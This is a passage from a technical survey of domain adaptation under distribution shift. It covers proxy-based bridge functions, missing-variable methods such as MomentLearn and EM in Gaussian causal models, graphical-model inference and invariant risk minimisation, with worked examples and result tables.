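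Analysts can detect this problem in advance because the matrix of proxy probabilities is observable. In simulations with 20,000 records, Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues found that errors grew as this matrix came closer to being singular, and that its estimated condition number was a good guide to the true one. They also tested the method on Expedia hotel searches, estimating how the top position in a list affects clicks, with price as the proxy for unrecorded features of the hotel. They took the true effects from searches that ranked hotels at random. The average error over 18 target hotels was 0.044, a small improvement on the 0.051 from making no adjustment with the same source data.

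More data can make up for a weak proxy, but it cannot remove the bias left by an incomplete one. *Contrastive Proxy Forests* (Hong, Gao and Liu, 2026) explains, for treatment effects, that proxies reflecting only part of the confounder adjust for that part alone. Rich records can have the same problem, because compressing them can discard the relevant part. In hospital notes, the number, type and length of the reports explained 40% of the variation in the leading principal components beyond the recorded covariates, while laboratory values explained less than 1%. The paper's method instead keeps what two kinds of record, such as notes and electrocardiograms, have in common, assuming that only the confounder and recorded covariates link the two. In simulations with large amounts of irrelevant variation, the linear R² for U fell from 0.85 to 0.61 with principal components and to 0.72 with this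 method. Using about 2,200 raw columns as proxies, without compression, gave an error for survival time roughly three times as large as the method's.

### A two-stage estimator

For images and other high-dimensional inputs, Tsai and colleagues estimate the bridge with kernels, which replace each variable by a long vector of features φ. In the concept setting there are two regressions on source data:

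1. Predict the proxy's features φ(w) from x and c. The result μ̂(x, c) estimates the average features of the proxy for patients with those values.
2. Predict the label from μ̂(x, c) and φ(c), choosing the h that minimises

(1/2n) Σ_j ( y_j − ⟨h, φ(c_j) ⊗ μ̂(x_j, c_j)⟩ )² + λ‖h‖².

Here ⟨·,·⟩ is an inner product and ⊗ forms all products of the two sets of features. The first regression replaces each patient's own proxy with the average for similar patients, just as the hospital calculation used the shares 45.4% and 70% rather than individual values of W. This step distinguishes the method from using W as an ordinary input. Both regressions have closed-form solutions.

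To adapt the predictor, one uses unlabelled target records to estimate the average features of W and C given x, then takes their inner product with ĥ. Predicting for a new patient then requires only x. With several source domains, one fits the initial regression separately in each domain and replaces the features of C with those of X. Classification uses one bridge per label and predicts the label with the highest score.

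### Simulations and chest X-rays

In the concept setting, Tsai and colleagues reused the simulated task from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues. As the shift grew, the bridge estimator's AUROC stayed nearly constant and close to that of an oracle trained on labelled target data. The eigendecomposition and the autoencoder, which both recover the hidden group, got worse. The bridge estimator had the advantage of using the proxies W and concepts C from the target. Giving the eigendecomposition the target's proxies did not improve its results, though it still lacked the target's concepts.

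The simulations with several domains left out the concepts and used three source domains of 3,200 records each.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of group 0, sources | 10%, 20% and 30% | 40%, 50% and 60% | 70%, 80% and 90% |
| Share of group 0, target | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| AUROC, ERM on pooled sources | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.848 |
| AUROC, bridge function | 0.885 | 0.932 | 0.857 |
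| AUROC, oracle | 0.943 | 0.943 | 0.888 |

The bridge closed 59% of the gap between ERM and the oracle in task 1 and 77% in task 2, where the sources are closer to the target. In task 3 it closed only 22%, and its lead over ERM was smaller than the standard deviation between runs. Methods that use no target data, such as invariant risk minimisation (0.799 in task 1), did about as well as ERM, so the bridge's gains seem to come from the target's unlabelled proxies.

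The test on real data used chest X-rays from the MIMIC-CXR collection, and the task was to predict from an X-ray whether the radiologist had reported no abnormality. Tsai and colleagues created the shift by resampling the data so that a patient's sex became a misleading clue. In the most extreme source domain, 10% of the women and 90% of the men had no reported abnormality, and across the target domains these proportions changed step by step until they had reversed. Age was the proxy, and a numerical summary of the radiology report was the concept.

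Adaptation using the concept recovered much of the accuracy that source-trained models lost. The test was favourable, though, because the "no finding" label also came from the report text. A hospital that has reports for its unlabelled X-rays could probably extract the labels directly from them.

Without the concept, adaptation from two source domains failed to beat kernel estimators that used only source data, though it did slightly better than logistic regression on the pooled sources. Tsai and colleagues suggest that the domains may have been too few or too alike for the amount of noise. In the two sources, 10% and 20% of the women had no finding, and each source supplied only 250 training examples. The hospital calculation with 10% and 12% shows how little similar sources reveal about the bridge. Age was also a speculative proxy, chosen because it was expected to correlate with radiological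 findings.

### Proxies that cannot tell some hidden values apart

Completeness requires the data to distinguish every hidden value from every other, which is a lot to ask of a crude proxy. An inspector who grades drones as "good" or "poor" cannot separate three levels of manufacturing quality. Rahiminasab and colleagues group together all values of U that give the proxy the same distribution and call each such group a latent equivalent class. The proxy's distribution is then a mixture over classes O_j:

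p(w | x, z) = Σ_j π_j(x, z) p(w | U in O_j),

where z is the domain and π_j(x, z) is the share of class j among cases with input x.

Their cross-domain rank condition requires the matrix of these shares, with one row per source domain and one column per class, to have rank equal to the number of classes. In the hospital example, with each group as a class, the rows for positive tests are (0.31, 0.69) and (0.80, 0.20), which are linearly independent. The condition is weaker than completeness because it does not require the data to separate hidden values within a class.

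The proof uses the fact that, under this condition, the target's class shares are a weighted combination of the sources' shares. Here the target row (0.97, 0.03) is 1.35 times the new source hospital's row minus 0.35 times the original one's. The proxy distributions combine in the same way, so every bridge that fits both sources gives the same target prediction:

1.35 × 0.34 − 0.35 × 0.68 ≈ 0.22.

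### What the rank condition leaves open

That every bridge gives the same answer does not make the answer correct. Suppose group 1 really consists of two subgroups with the same rate of positive tests and the same proxy distribution. After a positive test, 0% of one subgroup and 40% of the other have the disease. Both source hospitals have the subgroups in equal numbers, so group 1's disease rate is 0.2 there, as before. At the target hospital, everyone in group 1 belongs to the 40% subgroup. The true disease rate among its positive tests is then

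0.97 × 0.4 + 0.03 × 0.9 ≈ 0.41.

The source records and the target's test results and proxies are the same as before. The rank condition holds, and the method still gives 0.22.

Rahiminasab and colleagues intend their compatibility assumption to exclude such cases. It requires that there be numbers g_j(x), one per class, that give the average label in every domain when weighted by that domain's class shares. But they state it formally only for the source domains. With as many sources as classes and full rank, such numbers always exist, so the assumption excludes nothing. A correct prediction also requires the same numbers to hold in the target. They do if the hidden values within each class have the same average label given x, or if their proportions within the class do not change.

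The paper's discussion lists label-relevant variation within a class as a failure case and describes compatibility as "not directly testable". Extra source domains allow a partial check. With two classes, a third source hospital should fall on the line through the other two. The target could still be off the line, and only target labels would reveal this. Under the rank condition, the proxy does not have to distinguish every hidden value, but the method still assumes that values the proxy does not distinguish are interchangeable for the label.

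### Choosing which proxies to collect

If collecting a proxy means paying an expert, it makes sense to ask about the most informative cases. The active learning method of Rahiminasab and colleagues queries the cases whose estimated average proxy features are most uncertain, because high uncertainty means that earlier queries do not already cover a case and that it could add a new direction and raise the rank. They would have preferred to target uncertainty in the prediction itself, but their estimator does not measure uncertainty in the bridge. In two simulations, this rule gave lower and more stable errors than random queries, while choosing the most typical inputs made the error rise as queries accumulated.

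Two in five queries also return a label. The method uses the labelled target cases to adjust the source bridge, with penalties that keep it close to its original form. The table gives mean squared errors at the largest shift in each data set. The last two data sets have real inputs (from an infant health trial and US census records) but simulated hidden variables, proxies and labels.

| Data set | ERM with a few target labels | Source bridge, no target labels | Active method | Oracle |
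| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| dSprites images | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Infant health | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| Census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The active method comes close to the oracle on the last two data sets but remains far from it on the others. At the smallest shift, one of the simpler methods beats the active method on three of the five data sets.

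These experiments do not test the identification theorem, because their design violates the rank condition. The discrete proxy has four values, and hence four classes, but there are only two source domains. The continuous proxy is sin(8πU) plus noise, which creates infinitely many classes. The values of U within a class are also not interchangeable, because up to eight widely spaced values share a class and the label depends on U itself. Some of the gains must come from the target labels, since ordinary ERM with a few of those labels beat the label-free bridge at every level of shift in both fully simulated data sets.

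## Predicting when an environment lacks some variables

A proxy helps when no environment records the variable that matters. Often, though, some environments record it and others don't. For example, a research laboratory may sequence its patients' genes while a hospital does not. Standard methods for missing data handle scattered gaps, where the complete records show how the missing variable relates to the others. There may be no complete records when a whole environment lacks a variable.

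### Filling in the mean or averaging

Suppose the source records a genetic variant that the target does not. The disease risk is 0.8 for carriers and 0.1 for everyone else, and 10% of patients are carriers. A common fix is to fill in the average carrier status, 0.1, for every target patient. A linear model then predicts 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.17, which is the correct average risk. But if 60% of patients with a positive blood test are carriers, their risk is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.52, and the model still predicts 0.17 for them.

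The correct prediction marginalises over the missing variable v, weighting each E[Y | x, v] by p(v | x), where x is the recorded inputs. Filling in the mean of v gives the same answer if v is independent of x and the predictor is linear in v at each x, so an interaction between v and a recorded input causes no error by itself. An interaction between two missing variables does cause error if they depend on each other, because the average of their product then differs from the product of their averages. Nonlinear models can give wrong predictions even when the missing variable is independent of everything else. For example, a decision tree that separates carriers of a variant from non-carriers at 0.5 treats a filled-in value of 0.1 as a non-carrier and predicts 0.10.

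If p(v | x) comes from the source, the average is the source's p(y | x) and doesn't correct for any shift. Having p(v | x) from the target helps, for example from a small survey that tests target patients for the variant without diagnosing them.

### Changes in the rate of missing values

Missingness shift occurs when both environments record a variable but one loses more of its values. If values go missing completely at random and every gap has a marker, this is covariate shift. The markers become extra inputs, and importance weighting works as long as every pattern of gaps in the target also occurs in the source.

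Many records have no such marker, and a blank smoking history looks the same as "does not smoke". Suppose half of all patients smoke, and 40% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers have the disease. If source staff record every smoker, the disease rate among patients with no recorded smoking is 10%. If target staff record only half of the smokers, the same group has a rate of

(0.5 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.4) / 0.75 = 0.20.

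The patients are the same, but p(y | x) has changed. Deleting half of the source's smoking entries at random before training can correct for this. Only the ratio of the two recording rates matters, so this also works if the source staff miss some smokers. The ratio comes from the share of patients recorded as smokers, which falls from 50% in the source to 25% in the target. However, the share would also fall this much if fewer target patients smoked and the staff recorded them all, and then 0.10 would be correct.

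### A cause that the source never recorded

In the extreme case, the target records an input that the source does not. *Out-of-Variable Generalization for Discriminative Models* (Guo, Wildberger and Schölkopf, 2023) gives the example of two medical laboratories. Lab A, at a hospital, records lifestyle X1, a blood test X2 and the disease Y. Lab B records the blood test X2 and genomic data X3, and wants to predict Y. Neither lab has data on X3 and Y together. The distributions are the same at both labs, which differ only in what they record.

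Guo and colleagues assume that

Y = φ(X1, X2, X3) + ε,

with three independent causes and Gaussian noise ε. The best predictor at Lab A is f_s(x1, x2), the average of φ over X3. The best predictor at Lab B is f_t(x2, x3), the average over X1. Averaging out the remaining unshared variable must give the same function of the blood test in both cases:

E[ f_s(X1, x2) ] = E[ f_t(x2, X3) ] for every x2.

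This condition, called marginal consistency, does not determine the effect of X3. If μ3 is the mean of X3, adding c(x3 − μ3) to f_t leaves its average over X3 unchanged for any number c. Theorem 1 in the paper states that for any consistent f_t and any distance, another consistent predictor lies at least that far from f_t.

Labels at Lab B would identify f_t, but not the full function φ. For example, if X1 and X3 are independent coin flips, raising the outcome by 1 when they agree and lowering it by 1 when they differ changes φ but leaves both labs' predictors unchanged.

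If the labs' inputs depend on each other in a known way, one lab may be able to use the other's predictor. For example, if Lab A's inputs are an invertible function g of the causes that Lab B records, plus a little noise, Lab B can apply g to its own data to approximate Lab A's inputs, then use Lab A's predictor. Lab B could learn g from a third environment that records both sets of inputs.

### Information in the residuals

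When the inputs are independent, Guo and colleagues find the missing information in Lab A's prediction errors. X3 still affects Lab A's patients, but the lab does not record it, so its effect appears as noise with a particular distribution.

For example, suppose X3 is a variant that 10% of patients carry and that raises a severity score Y by 5. The best predictor without X3 adds the average effect, 0.5, to everyone's score. Apart from the ordinary noise, it is then 4.5 too low for carriers and 0.5 too high for the rest. The average cubed residual is

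0.1 × 4.5³ + 0.9 × (−0.5)³ = 9.

Lab B can compute the same quantity for the variant, k3 = E[(X3 − μ3)³] = 0.072. The ratio 9 / 0.072 is 125, and its cube root, 5, is the effect of the variant. If the variant lowered the score, the effect would be −5.

The general formula is

E[ (Y − f_s(x1, x2))³ | x1, x2 ] ≈ (∂φ/∂x3)³ k3 + E[ε³],

with the derivative taken at x3 = μ3. Squared residuals would not work as well, because they include the unknown noise variance and do not reveal the sign of the effect. In the third power, symmetric noise drops out. The formula is exact if φ is linear in x3 for each x1 and x2, however complicated the dependence on those two inputs. Otherwise it is a first-order approximation.

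The resulting method, MomentLearn, first fits f_s with a neural network. It then fits a second network h(x1, x2) so that k3 h³ matches the cubed residuals. Finally, it averages

f_s(x1, x2) + h(x1, x2)(x3 − μ3)

over sampled values of X1, which gives a prediction from x2 and x3 alone.

The third moment gives no information about the effect of X3 if X3 is symmetric about its mean, because k3 is then zero. This would be true of a normally distributed risk score, or of a variant that exactly half of all patients carry. Skewed noise is an equally serious problem. In the example, noise with a third moment of 9 would make a variant with no effect appear to raise the score by 5.

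Third moments also take a lot of data to estimate. If the ordinary noise in the severity score has a standard deviation of 5, the average cubed residual over 10,000 patients has a standard error of about 5.6, compared with a signal of 9. This calculation assumes the effect is the same for everyone, so that all the residuals can be pooled.

The main simulations avoid these difficulties by drawing inputs from a skewed (gamma) distribution and using a noise standard deviation of only 0.1. The table gives mean squared errors in the target, averaged over five random functions of each kind. The oracle is a predictor trained on labelled target data.

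| True function | Oracle | MomentLearn | Mean filled in | X3 ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Linear, with products of pairs | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.80 |
| The same, with squares | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| Random function of X1 and X2, plus a multiple of X3 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| The same, with a random function times X3 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
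| The same, with a random function times X3² | 0.18 | 0.67 | 1.31 | 1.46 |

MomentLearn nearly matches the oracle wherever the true function is linear in X3, as the theory predicts. When the function includes squared terms, MomentLearn still beats every method except the oracle, but in the last row its error is almost four times the oracle's. The mean-filling baseline is weak here because X3 was constant during its training, so the network could not learn X3's effect.

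In another simulation, MomentLearn beat a predictor trained directly on labelled target examples until about 100 of those examples were available. For that test, Guo and colleagues made the linear coefficient of X3 more than twice the combined size of the other two.

With skewed (lognormal) noise, most of MomentLearn's advantage disappeared. For the fourth kind of function in the table, its error was 0.82, higher than the 0.65 from ignoring X3. The only test on real data was to predict the fuel economy of cars from acceleration and weight when the source had the number of cylinders instead of weight. MomentLearn's error was 1.09, compared with 1.46 from ignoring weight. This result is weak evidence for the theory, because Guo and colleagues enlarged a tiny data set by resampling, and because heavier cars tend to have more cylinders, which violates the independence assumption.

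### Inference on a graph

In all these problems the target also lacks the label, so one can treat the label as another missing variable in a graphical model. *Domain Adaptation as a Problem of Inference on Graphical Models* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2020) builds such a model from several labelled sources. Its graph contains the inputs, the label, and a latent parameter θ for every conditional distribution that changes between environments. Each θ has one value per environment, whereas a hidden group U can differ from patient to patient. In the two-hospital example, the share of patients in group 1 would be such a parameter.

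The prediction for a target case with inputs x_k averages over the unknown parameters:

p(y_k | all target inputs) = ∫ p(y_k | x_k, θ) p(θ | all target inputs) dθ.

The unlabelled target inputs help by narrowing down θ, but only some of the parameters affect the prediction of Y. In the graph X1 → Y → X2, for instance, p(y | x1, x2) is proportional to p(y | x1) p(x2 | y), so a change in p(x1) does not affect it. In general, one needs to adapt only the distribution of Y given its parents and the distributions of Y's children given their parents.

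The method learns the graph from the sources by testing which variables still depend on the environment when others are held fixed. The arrows need not be causal. If patients choose a clinic according to their symptoms, p(symptoms) differs between clinics but p(disease | symptoms) does not, so the useful graph has an arrow from symptoms to disease, even though the disease causes the symptoms. Zhang and colleagues model each conditional distribution with a generative neural network that takes θ as an extra input.

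Because the approach is Bayesian, it gives an answer even when the target inputs do not determine θ. In an earlier version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a label Y of variance θ_Y and an input X equal to Y plus noise of variance θ_X. The target inputs determine only the sum θ_Y + θ_X, but prior distributions for the two variances make some splits of that sum more likely than others. They call this "soft" identifiability.

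The prediction depends heavily on the prior, though. The best prediction of Y is x times θ_Y / (θ_Y + θ_X). With the gamma priors in the example, this ratio has a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.2 whatever the sum is, so target data add nothing to what the prior implies about the ratio. In practice the prior has to come from the source environments, and two sources provide only two values of each parameter.

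The results were nevertheless good. One task was to identify which of 19 positions in a hallway a device was in, using Wi-Fi signal strengths that drift over time. Trained on two periods and tested on a third, the method was right 71%, 85% and 83% of the time, while no competitor exceeded 49%. On handwritten and printed digits, with the graph fixed as Y → X, it reached 90% accuracy on one hard target, where the best alternative reached 69%. It was slightly behind on the easiest target, scoring 96.6% against 97.9%. On blood cells from different patients, it beat a neural network trained on the pooled sources by only about one percentage point.

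### Expectation-maximisation with a known graph

Javidian (2026), in *An Expectation-Maximization Algorithm for Domain Adaptation in Gaussian Causal Models*, uses a more restrictive model that makes the calculation explicit. The graph is known, and every variable is a linear function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. All variables are observed in the source, but one variable, T, is unobserved in the target. The way T depends on its parents may differ between source and target, and so may the distributions of variables without parents. All other relations stay the same.

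The algorithm starts from the source's coefficients b for T's parents and noise variance σ² for T, then alternates between two steps.

1. Expectation: for each target record i, compute the mean μ_i and variance V of T given all the recorded variables, using the current b and σ².
2. Maximisation: regress the μ_i on T's parents to get a new b, and set σ² to the average of V + (μ_i − b·x_i)², where x_i holds the values of the parents.

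The second step includes V because μ_i is only a best guess. Treating the guesses as real data would make T look less variable than it is, which is the usual problem with replacing missing values with means. Javidian's version replaces the full regression with a single gradient step, which takes less computation in large graphs.

A small example shows why T needs recorded descendants. Suppose the graph is X → T → P, with T = bX + noise and P = T + noise, where X and both noise terms have variance 1. The coefficient b is 1 in the source and 3 in the target. Given X and P, the expected value of T is halfway between bX and P. Regressing this value on X in the target updates the estimate of b to (b + 3) / 2, because P rises by 3 there for each unit of X. Starting from the source value and holding σ² at 1, the estimate goes from 1 to 2, 2.5, 2.75 and on towards 3.

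Without P, the expected value of T is bX. Regressing this on X returns the same b, so the estimate stays at 1 however many target records there are. A noisy descendant helps little. If P's noise has a variance of 9, each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap. Javidian proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per round if the starting point is good enough and the recorded variables carry enough information about T.

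The algorithm attributes the change to T because it assumes that the relation between T and P is fixed. If b had stayed at 1 and the effect of T on P had risen from 1 to 3, P would also rise by 3 for each unit of X, and the estimate of b would still move to 3.

When the simulated data satisfied the assumptions and T's mechanism changed, the source's parameters gave a root-mean-square error of 6.3, which the algorithm reduced to 1.1. On a simulated 64-variable genetic network in which three other variables had shifted, R² (the share of variation explained) rose from about −0.10 to 0.57.

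The algorithm had mixed results on real measurements of ten signalling proteins in human immune cells. The source and target cells had received different stimulation, and Javidian hid each protein in turn. The algorithm improved four of the ten predictions, left four almost unchanged and made two worse. For the protein Erk, R² rose from 0.30 to 0.92, but for Mek it fell from 0.59 to −0.15. Javidian suspects that non-Gaussian data, hidden confounders and feedback between proteins contributed to the mixed results. Without target values of the missing protein, an analyst could not have known which predictions had improved and which had worsened.

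### Missing blocks of variables under label shift

Hospitals often lack whole blocks of data, such as scans or radiology reports. Wang, Dou and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal domain adaptation under label shift and blockwise missing modalities*, consider sources that each lack different blocks and a target that has all the blocks but no labels. They assume label shift, meaning that the distribution of the measurements given the outcome is the same in the sources and the target. At least one block, called the reference, must be present in every source and in the target.

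The method uses the reference block to estimate how common each outcome is in the target, much as the hospital example used the positive-test rate to find the group shares. It then weights each labelled source patient by the frequency of that patient's outcome in the target divided by its frequency in the source. After this weighting, it combines the other blocks, whose coordinates may differ between hospitals. In the target, it finds combinations of the reference and the other blocks that correlate strongly with each other. It then uses weighted regressions in each source to map the available blocks to the same coordinates.

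The weighting has to come first because the correlation between two blocks depends on how common the outcome is. Suppose two scores each average +1 in patients whose cancer recurs and −1 in the rest, and are independent within each group. Their covariance is 4r(1 − r), where r is the recurrence rate. It rises from 0.59 at a rate of 18% to 0.77 at 26%, even though the distribution of scores within each group stays the same.

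To make the final prediction, the method multiplies the estimated odds of each outcome by a likelihood ratio for each available block. If a block is missing, the method omits its factor rather than imputing its values. The calculation is exact if the blocks are independent given the outcome and the reference, and approximate otherwise.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by predicting whether kidney cancer would recur within a year of surgery. The 5,674 source patients entered the cohort between 2000 and 2016, and the 379 target patients between 2017 and 2022. Recurrence rose from 18% to 26% between the two periods. The method's average predicted risk was within 0.2 percentage points of the target rate, compared with 8.5 points for XGBoost, a standard tree-based method. The two methods ranked patients about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.903 and 0.901.

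The gain is therefore mainly in calibration. XGBoost's predictions were not corrected for label shift, so a simpler adjustment to them might have achieved much of the same gain. Also, 361 of the 379 target outcomes came from another algorithm rather than from physicians' judgements.

### When the stable cause is itself hidden

Sometimes the variable Z that determines the label is not recorded in any environment, and the recorded inputs reflect it only indirectly. For instance, a scan shows a tumour's properties Z mixed with the style of the scanner. In latent covariate shift, p(z) changes between environments but p(y | z) does not. This would be ordinary covariate shift if Z were recorded. Unlike in latent shift, the distribution of the inputs given Z may also change, as when the target hospital uses different scanners.

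A method for this problem has to learn Z from the inputs, and it can do so only up to some ambiguity. Part of this ambiguity is harmless, since a network that learns 2Z instead of Z can make the same predictions by halving a coefficient. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues note that any invertible transformation of their parameters θ can replace θ if the network changes to match.

A learned representation can mix Z with the scanner's style. If every source hospital scans its sickest patients on the same type of scanner, a representation of the scanner may predict the label as well as a representation of the tumour does, but it will fail where hospitals assign patients to scanners differently. Telling the two apart requires source environments in which the relation between scanner and disease varies.

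## How invariant risk minimisation works

Invariant methods can use variation between source environments in place of target data. They use it to find and discard spurious features, which are features whose relation to the label differs between environments, and predict from the rest.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the idea with photographs of cows and camels. Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another's. Green backgrounds predict cows in both collections, but not equally well, while the relationship between an animal's shape and its label is the same in both. Pooling the photographs hides this difference between background and shape. As Lopez-Paz (2026) describes in *Against All Likelihood*, a network trained on the pooled photographs can then take a shortcut to zero training error by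 labelling green pictures as cows and beige ones as camels, and memorising the exceptions.

The aim is a predictor f with a low worst-case risk,

max_e R_e(f),

where R_e is the risk in environment e and the maximum covers every environment that might occur, including those without training data.

### Invariant causal prediction

The idea comes from research on finding causes. If an experimenter changes anything in a system except Y itself, the distribution of Y given its direct causes stays the same. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this around and used stability across environments to find the causes. Their method, invariant causal prediction, has two steps:

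1. For every subset of the inputs, test whether the regression of Y on that subset is the same in all environments. A quick version fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment.
2. Keep only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable subset at most 5% of the time, the true set of causes passes with at least 95% probability. When it passes, the second step can select only true causes, because it keeps only the inputs that belong to every subset that passed.

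The method may also select no inputs. This always happens with a single environment, because the empty subset trivially passes the invariance test. Adding environments can only help, and the analyst doesn't need to know what changed in each one. Peters and colleagues proved that, in linear Gaussian models, the method can identify all the causes if each input is the sole target of an intervention in some environment. One extra environment can be enough if it changes the noise in all the inputs at once.

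But the method has to search through subsets of the inputs, and 30 inputs have more than a billion subsets. It also needs inputs that could plausibly be causes of Y, which individual pixels are not. In its basic form, it requires the noise in Y to have the same distribution in every environment.

### A linear example

Arjovsky and colleagues use a small example in which the noise does change. An environment has a variance s², and

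- X1 has mean 0 and variance s²
- Y = X1 + noise of variance s²
- X2 = Y + noise of variance 1

So X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. The table gives the least-squares coefficients in two training environments, one with s² = 1 and the other with s² = 4.

| Inputs used to predict Y | s² = 1 | s² = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 | 1 | 1 |
| X2 | 2/3 | 8/9 |
| X1 and X2 | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/5 and 4/5 |

Only the regression on X1 is stable. When both inputs are available, each is a noisy measurement of Y, with error variance s² for X1 and 1 for X2. The best combination weights them by their precision, which gives coefficients of 1/(s² + 1) for X1 and s²/(s² + 1) for X2. As s² rises, X1 predicts Y less accurately and the regression gives more weight to X2.

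ERM on equal amounts of data from the two environments gives coefficients of 0.29 for X1 and 0.71 for X2. Suppose that in the target environment s² = 1 and the effect of Y on X2 has changed sign, so that X2 = −Y + noise. The ERM predictor then has a mean squared error of about 5.5, compared with 2 for always predicting zero and 1 for using X1 as the prediction.

Reweighting the two training environments does not solve the problem, because any mixture of them gives X2 a coefficient between 1/2 and 4/5. Minimising the risk in the worst training environment does not either, because Arjovsky and colleagues show that this amounts to choosing such a mixture. Methods that select features with the same distribution in every environment would exclude X1, because its variance changes. Invariant causal prediction would also exclude X1, because the residual variance of Y given X1 rises from 1 to 4.

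### The IRM objective

IRM asks for less than invariant causal prediction. The noise may change, as long as the best prediction from the chosen features does not. IRM also learns the features instead of selecting them from a list. A representation Φ turns the inputs into features, and a classifier w turns those features into a prediction (Arjovsky and colleagues use the word "classifier" for regression too). The problem is to minimise

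Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ)

over Φ and w, subject to the constraint that, in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint means that E[Y | Φ(X) = h] is the same in all training environments for every feature value h that they share. In the linear example, keeping X1 satisfies this constraint, but keeping X2 does not. Discarding both inputs also satisfies it, since Y has mean zero in both environments. Keeping X1 is the better of the two stable options because its risks sum to 1 + 4 = 5, compared with 2 + 8 = 10 without any inputs.

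The problem has two levels because each constraint contains its own minimisation. Checking a single candidate Φ requires training the best classifier for each environment separately, and this would have to be repeated at every training step of a neural network because its representation changes each time.

### Deriving IRMv1

IRMv1, the practical version, replaces the constraint with a penalty for violating it. An obvious penalty is the squared distance between w and the best classifier for each environment, but this behaves badly. Take the environment with s² = 1, the features X1 and cX2, and a classifier that uses only X1. The best coefficients for these features are 1/2 and 1/(2c), so the squared distance is

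1/4 + 1/(4c²).

This is 0.5 at c = 1 and about 25 at c = 0.1, but 0 at c = 0, where X2 drops out. Gradient descent would therefore push c away from 0, the correct value.

Arjovsky and colleagues instead penalise the squared gradient of the risk with respect to w. For a convex loss and a linear classifier, this gradient is zero exactly when w is optimal. In the same example, the squared gradient is 4c², which falls smoothly to zero as c approaches zero.

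There is still a loophole. Dividing all the features by 10 and multiplying w by 10 leaves every prediction the same but makes the penalty 100 times smaller. Fixing w removes this freedom. For linear predictors, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that one feature and the fixed number w = 1 are enough to represent every invariant predictor. Φ(x) is then simply the prediction, and the IRMv1 objective is to minimise over Φ

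Σ_e { R_e(Φ) + λ [ d/dw R_e(w·Φ) at w = 1 ]² }.

The R_e(Φ) term is the ordinary training loss in environment e. The derivative shows whether scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would reduce that loss. It is zero if the predictions already have the best scale for that environment. λ sets how heavily a nonzero derivative is penalised, and λ = 0 gives ERM.

In the linear example, the ERM predictor has a derivative of +0.61 at s² = 1 and −0.61 at s² = 4. Its predictions are too large for one environment and too small for the other, although their scale is right on average. For a general predictor aX1 + bX2, the derivative is

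2 [ s² (a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² ].

This can be zero at two different values of s² only if b = 0 and the expression in round brackets is zero, which leaves a² = a, so a is either 0 or 1. The penalty therefore allows only two predictors, X1 and zero, and X1 has the lower training loss. With only one environment, a curve of predictors would satisfy the condition, including that environment's least-squares solution.

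Two environments are enough here because the predictor has only two coefficients. In general, requiring the correct overall scale is much weaker than requiring E[Y | Φ(X) = h] to be the same across environments. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) presents simple problems where IRMv1 chooses a predictor that is not invariant.

### Penalty weight and training schedule

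The penalty's weight, λ, has to be very large for the penalty to have its full effect. Near the invariant solution, a small coefficient b on X2 reduces the training loss in proportion to b, while the penalty can grow as slowly as b⁴. In the linear example, the best predictor for λ = 1,000 still has a coefficient of about 0.1 on X2. Reducing it to 0.01 requires a λ of about a million. The sample code that Arjovsky and colleagues published weights the penalty 100,000 times as heavily as the error.

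If a penalty this large applies from the start of training, a network with small initial parameters could get stuck near the predictor that always outputs zero. That predictor satisfies the condition in the linear example, and for large λ there is a local minimum close to it. According to *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent reimplementation, the original code starts with no penalty and switches to the full weight after some iterations. Training therefore starts as ERM, which learns both stable and spurious features, and the penalty then removes the spurious ones.

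Squaring a noisy estimate of the derivative overestimates the penalty on average, because the noise adds its own variance. IRMv1 therefore estimates the derivative on two separate batches from the same environment and multiplies the results.

Choosing λ is hard because there is no target data to test it on. In simulations with three training environments, Arjovsky and colleagues used one for validation. IRM recovered the true coefficients more accurately than both ERM and invariant causal prediction in all eight variants of the simulation, some of which included a hidden confounder.

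### Colored MNIST

The experiment that made IRM well known uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other, then flipped 25% of the labels at random. They coloured each image red or green so that colour agreed with the final label in 90% of cases in one training environment, 80% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment.

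The design depends on the label noise, which limits any predictor that uses only the digit's shape to 75% accuracy. Colour alone gives 85% on the pooled training data, so a method that minimises training error will rely more on colour than on shape.

| | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM (IRMv1) | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
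| Best possible invariant predictor | 75 | 75 |

IRM recovers most of the accuracy that ERM loses, though it falls about six percentage points short of a network given no colour information. Arjovsky and colleagues note that its predictions are not perfectly stable, especially at extreme values, where there are few examples.

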